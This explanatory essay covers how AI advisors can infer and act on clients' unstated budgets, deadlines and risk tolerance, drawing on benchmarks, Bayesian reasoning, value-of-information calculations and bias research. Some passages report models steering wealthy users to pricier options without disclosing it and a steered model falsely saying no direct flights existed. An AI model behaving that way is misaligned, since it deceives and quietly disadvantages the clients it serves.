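# How AI advisors should infer and act on a client's unstated budget, deadline and risk tolerance

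## What clients leave unsaid

An AI advisor is an AI model that recommends a course of action, or carries out professional work, for a client, who may be a person or an organisation. People now ask these models questions they would once have taken to a consultant or an accountant, often in a line or two. The request may leave out how much the client can spend, when they need the result, and how much can go wrong before they are in trouble. Good advice depends on all three, so the advisor has to decide how to handle the missing information.

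Suppose the owner of a small clinic asks an AI model which online booking system to buy, without mentioning a budget, a deadline or how much disruption the clinic could stand. The clinic can pay at most $300 a month, and its contract with the present supplier ends on 31 March. It depends on each week's appointment fees, so if a botched changeover lost two weeks of bookings, it could not pay its staff. An advisor that knew all this would rule out the expensive package with the best reviews. It would probably also rule out the cheapest product if the staff had to copy the patient list into it by hand during the busiest month. Without this information, it could recommend either product and argue for it well, and the owner might not discover the mistake until the first invoice arrived or patients were double-booked.

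### Budget, deadline and risk tolerance

Budget, deadline and risk tolerance are resource constraints, which limit the money or time a client can spend or the loss the client can accept. The clinic's budget has to cover the subscription, staff training and any month in which the clinic pays two suppliers at once. Its deadline is the date after which a working system is worth much less to it. Risk tolerance covers both how much risk the owner is willing to take and how much loss the clinic's finances can absorb. These limits affect one another, since a faster changeover usually costs more or carries more risk. An unstated constraint is a limit that applies to the client but is missing from the request.

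A goal determines what counts as having done the job, while constraints narrow down which ways of doing it are good. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how well AI models work with shoppers and travellers, pairs the goal of buying running shoes with the preferences that they cost under $80 and be white. For the clinic, the goal is a working booking system.

A missing constraint is much harder to notice than a missing goal. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, sometimes with full instructions and sometimes with one kind of information removed. The models completed 77.0% of runs with full instructions, 13.8% without the goal and 77.5% without the constraints. But when the constraints were removed, only 4.7% of runs kept to them, and none both kept to them and finished the task. The constraints were permissions and access rules, not budgets, and the graders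 applied rules that the instructions no longer contained, so the 4.7% doesn't measure carelessness. The results do show that a model can finish a task without any sign that a limit is missing. An advisor could likewise deliver a working booking system without noticing that it exceeds the client's budget.

In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a rule hard if a plan that breaks it is unacceptable, and soft if breaking it only makes the plan less good. A soft rule is a preference that the client would trade for something else. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which grades the advice that language models give, uses a stricter test for a hard constraint. The plan must be unworkable as stated, not just difficult, for a specific reason that someone could check. By that test, telling a person who has no savings to "set aside money each month" without saying how breaks a hard constraint.

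Clients do not reliably say which of their limits are hard and which are soft, and their wording can mislead. One traveller in *AcCoRD* wants a hotel for under $300 a night, which sounds like a hard limit, but would accept one under $400 if nothing cheaper turned up. Clients may also recognise a hard limit late. When Lee and colleagues watched 12 everyday users plan a trip, a wedding or a dinner, five moved rules from the soft list to the hard list only after a draft plan had broken them. The clinic's $300 could be a hard or a soft limit. A $340 system is useless if the clinic has only $300, but it may be a bargain if $300 is just the owner's idea of a fair price.

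### Four reasons for silence

A client may think a limit too obvious to mention. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) traces this habit to what the psychologists Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that people in conversation try to do no more work than mutual understanding requires. Speakers often start with a bare description and add detail as needed. This works less well with a language model than between people who share a lot of background. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) starts from a question posted online about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and when Opper AI put the question to 53 models, only five got it right across repeated trials. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh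 and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests with unstated requirements that a model could discover by exploring a simulated environment. The best model passed 48.3% of them. Both results date from early 2026, and newer models may well do better.

The clinic obviously has to keep seeing patients while the system changes. An advisor should assume this and build the recommendation around it, perhaps stating the assumption in half a sentence. Asking whether the clinic wants to stay open would waste the owner's time and make the advisor somewhat less credible.

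A limit may instead be tedious to state. The best evidence on this comes from a second study by Lee and colleagues, in which six expert planners used U-Define. The system lets people type rules in ordinary language and mark each as hard or soft, then uses software to check a model's plans against them. The planners, who included a construction superintendent with 32 years of experience, a grant accountant and an interior designer, each brought a planning task from their own work. Their hard rules were mostly professional constraints such as budgets and deadlines. One rule was to stay within $3,500, and another was that permits take a month to be approved. All six struggled to collect and enter the rules they needed. They had followed many of them for so long that they did so on "autopilot", and they could not recall them all on demand. Four simplified their tasks, partly for lack of time.

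The planners also assumed the system shared their professional background. It interpreted "one year" as twelve months when a university administrator meant the nine-month academic year, and it allowed a week to install a toilet, which usually takes a day. Five of the six planners proposed templates for recurring rules, three wanted the system to carry rules over from one project to the next, and two wanted it to import them from tools such as Excel.

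Six people is a very small sample, and the study used GPT-4, which is now an old model. The study is still informative because the software asked these experienced planners outright for their constraints, and they could not easily supply them. "Please list your requirements" is therefore a poor request to make of the clinic's owner, because it hands back the work the owner was avoiding. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, add that working out what help one needs is itself mentally demanding, and that people often expect a fluent assistant to fill the gaps. A better reply is a short draft for the owner to correct, since correcting a draft takes less effort than writing one. The draft might list two receptionists, a yearly contract and an accounts package that the new system must connect to.

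Sometimes the client does not know the answer. The owner may never have changed booking systems, and so may have no view on how many lost appointments would be too many. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, sort product features into three groups by what a buyer needs before forming a view on them. For some features, such as price or size, the buyer only needs to be asked. For others the buyer must first see examples, and for the third group someone must explain the technicalities. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and none could answer every question unaided. People went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of those where they asked for an explanation.

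These percentages count any written answer as a preference, so they are weak evidence of how firmly people held it. Gender was the only feature that all 25 participants treated in the same way, which means that at least one of them could not name a price without help, even though a sweater is far more familiar than clinic software. If an owner can't name a price either, the advisor should show two or three systems, explain what each costs and what its changeover would involve, and then ask which is tolerable. Jo and colleagues warn that a first suggestion can anchor a person's later thinking, which is a reason to show options that are fairly different from each other.

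Finally, the client may conceal the limit, sometimes out of embarrassment. In *Potential for Bias in Social Needs Data Collection and Screening Activities*, a study of health care settings, a patient in Indiana described how hard it is to say "I can't afford this" and the fear of losing the listener's respect. Concealment can lead clients to go against advice even when the advisor is human. For Scottish Widows' *Honesty gap emerges as one in four investors go against advice* (2026), Censuswide surveyed 1,001 UK investors with at least £100,000 to invest. Of those who had gone against their adviser's recommendation, 34% said it was because they had not disclosed something the adviser needed to factor in, according to Financial Planning Today's *1 in 4 clients act against adviser recommendations*.

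The other motive is commercial and sound, because a seller who learns the most a buyer would pay can charge up to that figure. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) describes a simulation in which a language model shopped for headphones on behalf of invented consumers whose limits ran from $50 to $500. When the model received only a description of the consumer, a second model that read the conversation with the seller produced estimates that rose dollar for dollar with the true limit, though they missed it by $48 on average. When the shopping model received the exact budget and an order to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar of budget. The simulation covered only one kind of product, but it suggests that a client who describes their circumstances and withholds the number may reveal more to a seller than one who tells the advisor the number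 in confidence.

An owner who is being discreet about their budget needs a reason to answer and an easy way to decline. University students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tended to give a chatbot sensitive information when they believed it mattered to the response. The advisor can explain that the suitable products differ sharply above and below a certain price, and invite the owner to pick a range. If the owner declines, the advisor can recommend one system for each range. It should also tell the owner clearly whether anyone else will see the budget, particularly if the same model will negotiate with suppliers.

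A client who leaves out the budget because it seems obvious may send the same message as one who is ashamed of it. The advisor therefore has to guess the reason for the omission as well as the limit itself. Until it has some evidence, it is safer to ask a brief question that would suit several kinds of client, say why it is asking, and include "not sure" among the possible answers.

### What the model can see and what it can spend

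A human consultant who visited the clinic would notice the worn carpet, the full waiting room and the receptionist's reaction to the mention of new software. An AI model has only the conversation, the files it is given and whatever its tools return. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, lists limited knowledge of the deployment context among the main causes of unsafe or unhelpful behaviour. Tools can supply some of the missing context, but not all of it. In *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), models worked in simulated companies, where they could read documents and question scripted staff. When the instructions set out the rules and constraints, the three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82, on a scale where 1 matches an expert's solution. When the models had to discover the constraints themselves, they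 scored between 0.39 and 0.62.

A model that works as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of actions instead of only writing an answer, can spend the client's money and time itself. Alavi and Nozari describe a growing share of consumer purchases in which agents search, compare and pay. An agent working for a clinic might sign a twelve-month subscription or take the old booking page offline on a Monday morning, and either action would breach the owner's unstated limit before the owner had read any advice. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

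An advisor's questions take up the client's time and effort. Yang and colleagues deducted points for messages to staff, trial runs and days of waiting, without telling the models that contact would lower their scores. These deductions lowered the leading models' final scores by between 0.14 and 0.22.

### Four ways to respond

When a client leaves a constraint unstated, an advisor can infer the likely limit from the request and whatever came with it. It can ask the client, and hold back the work that depends on the answer. It can assume, going ahead on a guess and either telling the client about it (a stated assumption) or not (a silent one). Or it can push back by telling the client that the request conflicts with a constraint or with the request's own purpose, and offering an alternative.

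OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, tells them to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This leaves a good deal to judgement, and one reply can combine inferences, stated assumptions and questions. If an owner describes their clinic as "small", an advisor might infer that hospital packages are out of the question, state its assumption that the clinic will stay open throughout the changeover, and ask only for the present contract's end date. If that date is next Friday, the advisor can say that a safe changeover by then is unlikely and suggest extending the contract by a month.

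## Inferring a constraint from the evidence

An advisor that infers a client's budget starts with a rough belief about what similar clients can spend and revises it as evidence arrives. Statisticians call the starting belief a prior, and Bayes' rule gives the size of each revision. The evidence can come from the wording of the request, the client's role, any files, past purchases, or options the client has turned down.

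Suppose half of the small clinics that ask about booking systems have less than $5,000 to spend in the first year. The advisor's prior probability that this clinic has a low budget is then 50%. The owner mentions being the clinic's only practitioner. Suppose 60% of low-budget owners would mention this, and 20% of other owners. Among 100 clinics, 30 of the 50 with low budgets would mention it, and so would 10 of the other 50. Of those 40 owners, 30 have a low budget, so the probability rises from 50% to 75%.

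The calculation is shorter with odds. A low-budget client is three times as likely as another client to make the remark, and this likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 1 by three gives 3 to 1, which is 75% again. The prior also matters, because if only one clinic in five had a low budget, the same remark would raise the probability to just 43%.

An advisor can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the owner adds that the clinic is "small", which low-budget clients also say more often. Nearly every owner who works alone would call the clinic small, so the word adds almost nothing once the advisor knows the owner works alone. If the advisor multiplied the odds by three again, it would arrive at 90% when the evidence supports 75%.

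Even at 75%, one owner in four can spend more than the advisor thinks. Whether the advisor should act on the guess or ask depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which the arithmetic so far doesn't include.

### Strong and weak evidence

The likelihood ratios below are invented, but they show how far apart kinds of evidence can be.

| Evidence about the clinic | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a budget under $5,000 (prior 50%) |
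|---|---|---|
| An invoice for the present system at $250 a month | 10 | 91% |
| The owner works alone | 3 | 75% |
| An email signature that reads "practice owner" | 1.5 | 60% |
| A plain, informal writing style | 1.1 | 52% |
| No mention of money | 0.9 | 47% |

The invoice is strong evidence because it records what this client paid for this kind of product, but it doesn't establish a limit. The owner might be willing to pay $400 for something better, or might be leaving the supplier because $250 was too much. A rejected option can reveal an upper limit if the advisor knows why it was rejected. If the client says "we looked at that one and couldn't afford it," the budget is below that option's price. Knowing that "the staff hated it" doesn't help the advisor estimate the budget.

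A client's purchases of other things are less direct evidence of their budget. *πCreds* (2026) includes a test in which language models use a list of a person's recent purchases to pick one of six household income brackets. Even a correct answer would only identify the income bracket, and plenty of people with high incomes want a cheap booking system.

A job title rules out some budgets but still leaves a wide range. A "practice owner" isn't a hospital purchasing department, but could rent a single room or own a chain of ten clinics. Writing style is even weaker evidence. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model, could guess facts about users from about 7,500 real chatbot conversations. On education, perhaps the closest of these facts to wealth, it scored 33 out of 100. Random guessing would have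 scored the same, and always naming the most common level would have scored 60.

Age and context also affect how much a piece of evidence should count. *MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI assistants for map services, gives explicit rules for this. The weight starts as the share of a user's past choices that support a preference. The rules multiply that share by 0.8 if it reflects a routine habit rather than recent behaviour, by a factor for whether the preference is growing or fading, and by a factor between 0.5 and 1.2 for how well it fits the present session. One user in the test drove on 85% of local trips. A steady habit of that strength gets a weight of 0.82 if the user has just been driving, and 0.34 if the session contradicts it. These weights are set by hand and aren't probabilities, but the principle also applies to the clinic. A three-year-old invoice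 should count for much less once the owner mentions taking on a partner since then.

A client's silence about money is weak evidence of a high budget. A wealthy client may not bother to mention a budget, but a client with little to spend often has reasons to leave it out too. If 90% of high-budget clients and 80% of low-budget clients leave the budget out, silence raises the probability of a high budget from 50% to only 53%. An advisor that treats silence as permission to spend is assuming something the client never said.

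### Failing to find evidence and failing to use it

An advisor can miss the clinic's budget because it never opens the folder that contains the invoice, or it can read the invoice and still recommend a $600 package. Three benchmarks from 2026 help separate these failures, although none is mainly about budgets.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter mostly documented models failing to look for evidence. The models operated a simulated iPhone and could not ask the user questions. In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. The phone's sound is skewed heavily to one side, so one listener would hear very little, but a model discovers this only if it checks the accessibility settings. The researchers examined 156 runs in which a model met some of the requirements and could have discovered the rest. One common pattern was that the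 model acted on the phone's initial state without exploring further.

The best pass rate, 48.3%, understates how well the models would do in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, also met 72.7% of the individual criteria on average. But an advisor that meets most of the requirements can still do harm if it misses the budget.

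Bai and colleagues built their test from the logs of real map users, which makes its unstated needs more natural. They compared what each user typed with what the user did next, identified what the request left unsaid, and kept only needs that an assistant could have inferred beforehand. For example, a user who has just arrived by train and asks how to get to a hospital probably has no car. Across 500 requests and 12 models, the best score was 0.93 for stated needs and 0.72 for unstated needs. The models could call a tool that returned the user's profile and history, but they seldom did.

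Most of the shortfall remained when the researchers gave two of the models the profile directly, so that they didn't have to find the evidence themselves. Their scores on unstated needs rose by only about 3% and 4% in relative terms.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) found the same weakness in shopping. Each of its 662 tasks has about ten requirements for a product on Amazon. Roughly 60% are in the shopper's query, 20% are in a profile, and the model can learn the remaining 20% only by asking the right question. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the query, 69.8% of those in the profile and 70.9% of those it had to ask about. Almost all of the seven models read the profile but chose products that didn't fit it, even though the preferences there needed no subtle inference. A typical one just gives the preferred colour as black.

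Requirements that the query only hinted at were even harder. The seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy on tasks with at most one such hint and 27.2% on tasks with three or more, whereas adding plainly stated requirements did not lower accuracy. Some of the hints were more obscure than most real clients would give, such as a shopper's request for an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", meaning micro USB. A clinic owner who says "we're not a hospital" gives a much easier hint. Newer models have since come out, so the exact scores will go out of date sooner than the distinction between finding a requirement and using it.

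The two failures call for different remedies. To address the failure to look, *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before any search in which the model estimates the gap between the literal request and what the person probably needs. The estimate sets a maximum of zero to five lookups. On 100 questions in a simulated town, this method covered slightly more of the unstated needs than a standard agent did, a gain of 0.07. On plain factual questions, it averaged 1.4 lookups, compared with eight for a system that consulted every tool, but it was less accurate (0.70 against 0.77). The size of the estimated gap was a poor guide to how much a search would help. The step seems to work mainly by prompting the model to look and by limiting how much it searches through private information.

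More searching won't help an advisor that ignores what it has found. A plausible remedy is to make it list the constraints it has inferred, with the evidence for each, and check every option against the list before recommending one. For the clinic, this check would put "$250 a month at present" next to the $600 package, making the mismatch hard to miss.

### Do models infer social class?

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to detect such inferences from a model's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, they studied Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model that is now long out of date. They had language models write thousands of conversations featuring imaginary users of lower, middle and upper socioeconomic status, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the user's status from Llama's internal activity.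 The best probe was right 97% of the time.

The researchers also altered that activity while the model answered questions. The model at first offered direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. When they pushed its internal state towards "low status", it answered falsely that no direct flights were available, which goes beyond tailoring advice.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the probes with a classifier that used only the words and letter patterns of the conversations, without a language model. It identified status 96% of the time. The artificial conversations evidently contained so many class cues that a high score proves little about what Llama itself had inferred. The recheck doesn't show that Llama failed to infer status, and it doesn't undermine the Hawaii result. But that result came from deliberate tampering, so it doesn't show how often a model would make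 such an inference without intervention.

Later studies used real conversations. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) put people's chat histories before questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users with the same qualifications. Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of this with three other open models and measured the size of the effect. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between groups averaged $360, but the recommendations for two individual chat histories could differ by $20,000.

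The topic of the earlier conversation affected the recommended salary far more than the user's group did. Talk of luxury travel raised it, and talk of budget travel or job hunting lowered it, so someone who had once asked for cheap hotels would be advised to ask an employer for less money. The holidays should have made no difference, because the salary questions already gave the job, the city and the applicant's experience.

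Models also respond inconsistently to signs of identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues signalled race through names, dialect, chat histories and explicit labels, across 14.8 million prompts that also covered gender. The model's answers shifted almost identically when Black and White users signalled their race in the same way (a correlation of 0.98), but the shifts were less alike when the same group signalled its race in different ways (0.66). Dialect was the least consistent signal. Names alone may have no effect. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested applications for loans, jobs and medical care that differed only by name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical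 correction.

The effects are much larger when a model has real information about money than when it has only a client's prose, from which it does not accurately infer class. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 32 invented users, all called Alex, who made identical requests for flights, health insurance or a graduate programme. The models chose from the same 200 options and could read the user's profile or emails. Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain that gave reliable data. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect, recommending flights that cost $198 more and insurance that cost $284 a month more.

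When users expressed no price preference, the models' recommendations to wealthy users were 36 percentile points higher in the price ranking than those they made when they knew nothing about the user. Recommendations to low-income users barely changed. Some of this could be good advice, since wealthier people may well want a better seat, but the models were in effect treating a wealthy client's silence about price as willingness to pay.

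When the users asked for the cheapest flight, differences in taste could no longer justify recommending more expensive flights to wealthy users. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income ones, although the list included a $91 ticket. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap between the two groups was about $20. Few responses disclosed that the model had considered anything besides price.

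A little evidence could also distort advice more than a lot. Opus 4.8 showed a gap of $248 on flights after reading two emails, and $59 when it could read the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern and nearly always opened the two financial emails first. An advisor that stops reading at the first clue about a client's finances gives that clue too much weight.

Priyanshu and colleagues add that using an email about a retirement account to choose a flight violates the expectations the user had when sharing it, even if the user benefits. The clinic's owner would expect an advisor to read the supplier's invoice, but might not expect it to read the owner's personal bank statements just because they are in the same inbox.

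### The stereotyping objection

Many people would say that an advisor should never infer a client's means from dialect, postcode or gender, because doing so is stereotyping. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Dialect, postcode and gender track wealth only as averages over groups.
2. An advisor that relies on them treats the client as a typical member of a group.
3. Its mistakes fall on the same people again and again, and take options away from them.
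4. The advisor could learn about the constraint in some other way.

If all four hold, the advisor should not use these cues to set a client's budget.

The claim about averages is true, but it is weak evidence about any one client. If a postcode raised the odds of a low budget by half, a prior of 50% would rise to 60%, and an advisor that assumed a low budget for every client there would be wrong about four in ten.

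The complaint about treating people as typical isn't enough on its own to rule out inferences from dialect, because it would also rule out inferences that seem harmless. The inference from "I work alone", for example, treats the owner as a typical owner who works alone. But working alone is relevant to how much the clinic can earn, and the owner chose to mention it and can qualify it in the next sentence. Clients can't easily withdraw their dialect, which shows in every message whether they want it to or not.

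The premise about repeated mistakes is the most serious one. Random errors even out over a person's life, but an advisor that misjudges a dialect will misjudge it every time. A second opinion may not help, because models from different companies tend to make the same adjustments. Priyanshu and colleagues found correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 between GPT, Gemini and Qwen models in how they steered different wealthy users. The client may also never learn what they missed, such as a university left off a student's list. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), the reputation score of the universities that a Mistral model recommended fell by 41% when the profile changed from high to low economic class, even though many universities offer scholarships.

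As for other ways to learn the constraint, the advisor can usually ask, or offer one option at each of two prices.

A critic could reply that ignoring these cues isn't neutral. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), simulated people accumulated less wealth when they followed advice given in response to prompts by people with low financial literacy. Taking every request at face value therefore favours clients who know what to mention. This is a good reason to look harder for evidence about the client's finances, but it doesn't make dialect better evidence. The original objection holds against using dialect, postcode or gender to judge a client's means, but not against other inferences, such as using a postcode to work out which suppliers serve the area.

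Hiding the sensitive facts from the model is not enough to prevent the problem. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked access to employment details, GPT-5.5's gap on insurance grew by 40%, apparently because the model relied more on the remaining financial details. Blocking the financial information removed most of the gap, but an advisor can hardly help with budgets without it. Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base advice on the user's characteristics, but this worked only for political questions.

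### Does it help if the client can see the inference?

Inference may be acceptable as long as the client can see and correct it. Chen and colleagues gave 19 people a chatbot with a panel showing its guesses about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Participants could change any guess and get a new answer. They rated their desire to see the guesses 6.1 out of 7, and one said that if the model was always going to have such a picture, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

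The panel also showed participants bias they would otherwise have missed. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set the status to "low", and got eight days. In ordinary use, clients have no other answers to compare theirs with, which is why *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) calls this kind of sorting "both personalized and invisible".

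But showing people the guesses doesn't solve every problem. Five participants in the study found it uncomfortable to see them, and one pointed out that a person of low status might not enjoy having to label themselves that way. A woman got better answers after she set her gender to male than she had with the accurate label. The study did not check whether the guesses about status were right. Its participants were mostly students and researchers, so it is weak evidence of how a struggling business owner would react to the label "lower".

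A correction also has to change the advice. When users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the cheapest flight, it still recommended more expensive tickets to the wealthy ones. Stating a maximum price in dollars worked much better and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

An advisor should therefore tell the client what constraint it has inferred, without commenting on what sort of person the client is. It could tell the clinic's owner, "I've assumed you can spend up to $5,000 in the first year, because your present system costs $3,000. Is that right?" The owner can correct the figure without revealing anything about their social position. Giving the reason also exposes evidence the advisor shouldn't use, such as the way the owner speaks.

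However, the stated reason may not be the real one. Chen and colleagues note that language models are unreliable at explaining how they reached an answer, and a model could cite the invoice when the dialect was the deciding factor. Developers can check by sending the same request with only the cue changed. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) did this for financial advice in India, varying details such as caste, gender and district, and found that they substantially changed both the projected figures and how the models framed their advice.

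## When a question is worth asking

Suppose an advisor thinks there is a 70% chance that the clinic has a low budget. Whether it should act on that guess or ask the owner depends on how bad a mistake would be. Decision theory accounts for this with the value of information, which is how much the advisor should expect the answer to improve its decision. The advisor should ask if that improvement outweighs the trouble the question causes.

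### The value of an answer

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to language models. One of their examples is a request to book a flight to London, which leaves out the budget, the departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers. They define the value of a question q in a way that comes down to this:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(y) − V(now)

Here y is an answer the client might give, P(y) is its probability, and V(y) is the expected value of the advisor's best action after hearing it. The sum runs over all possible answers. V(now) is the expected value of the best action without asking. The advisor asks only if VoI(q) is greater than the value lost by asking.

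Suppose the clinic is choosing between a small booking system and a large one. The table gives the benefit of each in points, which can stand for money, hours saved or anything else the owner cares about, as long as the burden of answering a question is measured on the same scale.

| | Small system | Large system |
|---|---|---|
| Low-budget clinic | 80 | −40 |
| High-budget clinic | 50 | 100 |

The large system harms a low-budget clinic because the clinic can't keep up with the payments. The small one still helps a high-budget clinic, but only half as much as the large one would.

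At a 70% chance of a low budget, the small system yields 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 points on average, and the large one yields 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 100 = 2. The advisor can therefore average at most 71 without asking. If it had a true answer, it would match the system to the budget every time and average 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100 = 86, so the question is worth up to 15 points. Even if the owner had to dig out last year's accounts to answer, and that trouble counted as a loss of 5 points, the question would be well worth asking.

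The 15 points all come from the 30% of cases in which the answer changes the recommendation, each of which gains 50 points. If the advisor were already 95% sure of a low budget, the answer would change the recommendation in only one case in 20, and the question would be worth 2.5 points. The advisor should then recommend the small system without asking. Evidence the advisor can find for itself also makes asking less valuable. If an old invoice raised the probability of a low budget to 91%, the question would be worth 4.5 points, and the advisor should not ask it if asking took away 5 points.

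These figures hold only if the owner answers correctly. An owner who has never thought about the budget, or is embarrassed by it, may not. If one owner in ten gave the wrong answer, the question's value would fall from 15 to 5.1, and if one in five did, it would fall to zero. An advisor that heard "high budget" would then still see a 37% chance of a low one, enough to make the small system the safer recommendation. It would recommend the small system whatever the owner said, so it would have no reason to ask.

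Asking the client a question is useful only if the advisor uses the answer. In theory, the value of information is never negative, because an advisor can ignore an answer that doesn't help, but some models also ignore answers that would help. The shopping models that Du and colleagues tested, for example, often read a preference and then chose a product that didn't fit it.

Dong and colleagues compared their value-of-information method with a simpler rule, under which a model keeps asking questions until its confidence passes a threshold such as 90%. In one test, models played a guessing game in which they could ask yes-or-no questions. Identifying one of 100 animals earned 1 point, and identifying one of 15 diseases from a real patient's chat with a doctor earned 10. In an example with the same penalty for each question, the value-of-information method kept asking about the disease for several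 rounds after the confidence rule had stopped. An advisor helping someone invest their savings should likewise ask more about how much loss they can bear than about minor preferences, because a wrong guess would do far more damage.

The confidence rule also needed retuning whenever the penalty for asking a question changed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best threshold was 90% at the lowest penalty and 50% at ten times that penalty. The value-of-information method needed no tuning, and it matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. At the highest penalty, however, it scored 0.96 points lower than a model that asked nothing. The method relies on the model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

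### When the client can correct a mistake

So far the advisor has had only one chance to get the recommendation right, but in an ordinary conversation the owner can say that a recommendation doesn't fit. Suppose that correcting a wrong recommendation loses 3 points. If the advisor recommends the small system straight away, a low-budget clinic gets 80 points, and a high-budget clinic objects and ends up with 100 − 3 = 97. The average is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 97 = 85.1. Asking first loses 5 points, which leaves an average of 86 − 5 = 81. Recommending first is better unless asking loses less than 0.9 points, which is the 30% chance of a mistake multiplied by the 3 points lost by correcting it.

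This result holds only if the client notices the error and reports it in time. Here the error is recommending a small system to a clinic that could afford the large one. The clinic's owner would have a working system and no obvious reason to complain. If such owners spoke up only half the time, acting first would score 78 points, compared with 81 for asking. They would have to speak up about 71% of the time for the two approaches to score the same.

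The opposite error, recommending a large system to a clinic that can't afford it, is easier to notice, but the owner may not notice it until after signing a yearly contract, when the loss from correcting it is far more than 3 points. Acting first therefore suits a draft recommendation that the owner will read before anyone spends money, but not an agent that places the order itself.

### How a language model can make the choice

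Real requests don't come with a table of payoffs, so the model has to estimate the probabilities and values for itself. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a method called REVOIR that has a language model do this without any extra training. In their test on ambiguous questions, it worked as follows:

1. The model lists five things the client might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It then scales the scores to add up to one, which turns them into rough probabilities.
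2. It drafts a reply and rates how well the reply would serve each interpretation. The average rating, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of replying now.
3. If the client can correct the reply, the model imagines what the correction would be under each interpretation and drafts a better reply. It adds the expected value of this second attempt, minus the client's effort, to the value of replying now.
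4. It writes five possible questions. For each one, it imagines the client's answer under every interpretation, updates its probabilities, drafts the reply it would then give, and rates that reply. The average rating minus the cost of the exchange is the value of asking.
5. If the best question is worth more than replying now, the model asks it and starts again with the client's real answer. Otherwise it sends the reply.

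In the main runs, the model could write up to 100 words per message and the client up to 50 without penalty. Beyond those limits, the penalty rose steadily with length.

In the third step, the model estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of its most likely interpretation. For the clinic this would be 30%, as in the calculation above. This shortcut implicitly assumes that clients report every mistake.

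The test used factual questions with more than one reasonable reading, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed several times. Another language model played the client and was given the intended reading. GPT-5.4-mini answered more accurately with REVOIR than when its ordinary reasoning determined whether to ask. Two methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

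With the small model Llama 3.1 8B and the most generous word limits, letting the client correct REVOIR reduced its questions from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation, with 1.3 corrections and about the same accuracy. For the other methods, the total number of questions and corrections rose.

Accuracy improved modestly. When the answer was final, Llama scored 0.49 out of 1 if it asked no questions, 0.54 if it decided when to ask, and at most 0.55 with REVOIR. But a version that was given the right answer in advance scored only 0.62, so there was little room to improve.

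Real clients may miss some errors that a simulated client catches, even with their own intentions written out in front of them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave people 89 of the conversations, along with what the client had really meant, and asked whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The simulated client had rejected 18 of these answers, but the human readers accepted ten of the 18. Six of the ten looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the client had meant. The numbers are small, but they suggest that correcting later would work less well in practice than it did in the simulation.

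The second task was cooking in a simulated household, where each user had hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". REVOIR ran on Llama 3.1 70B. The results below are for users whose preferences the model had not seen.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Trained to ask clarifying questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
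| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, given examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |

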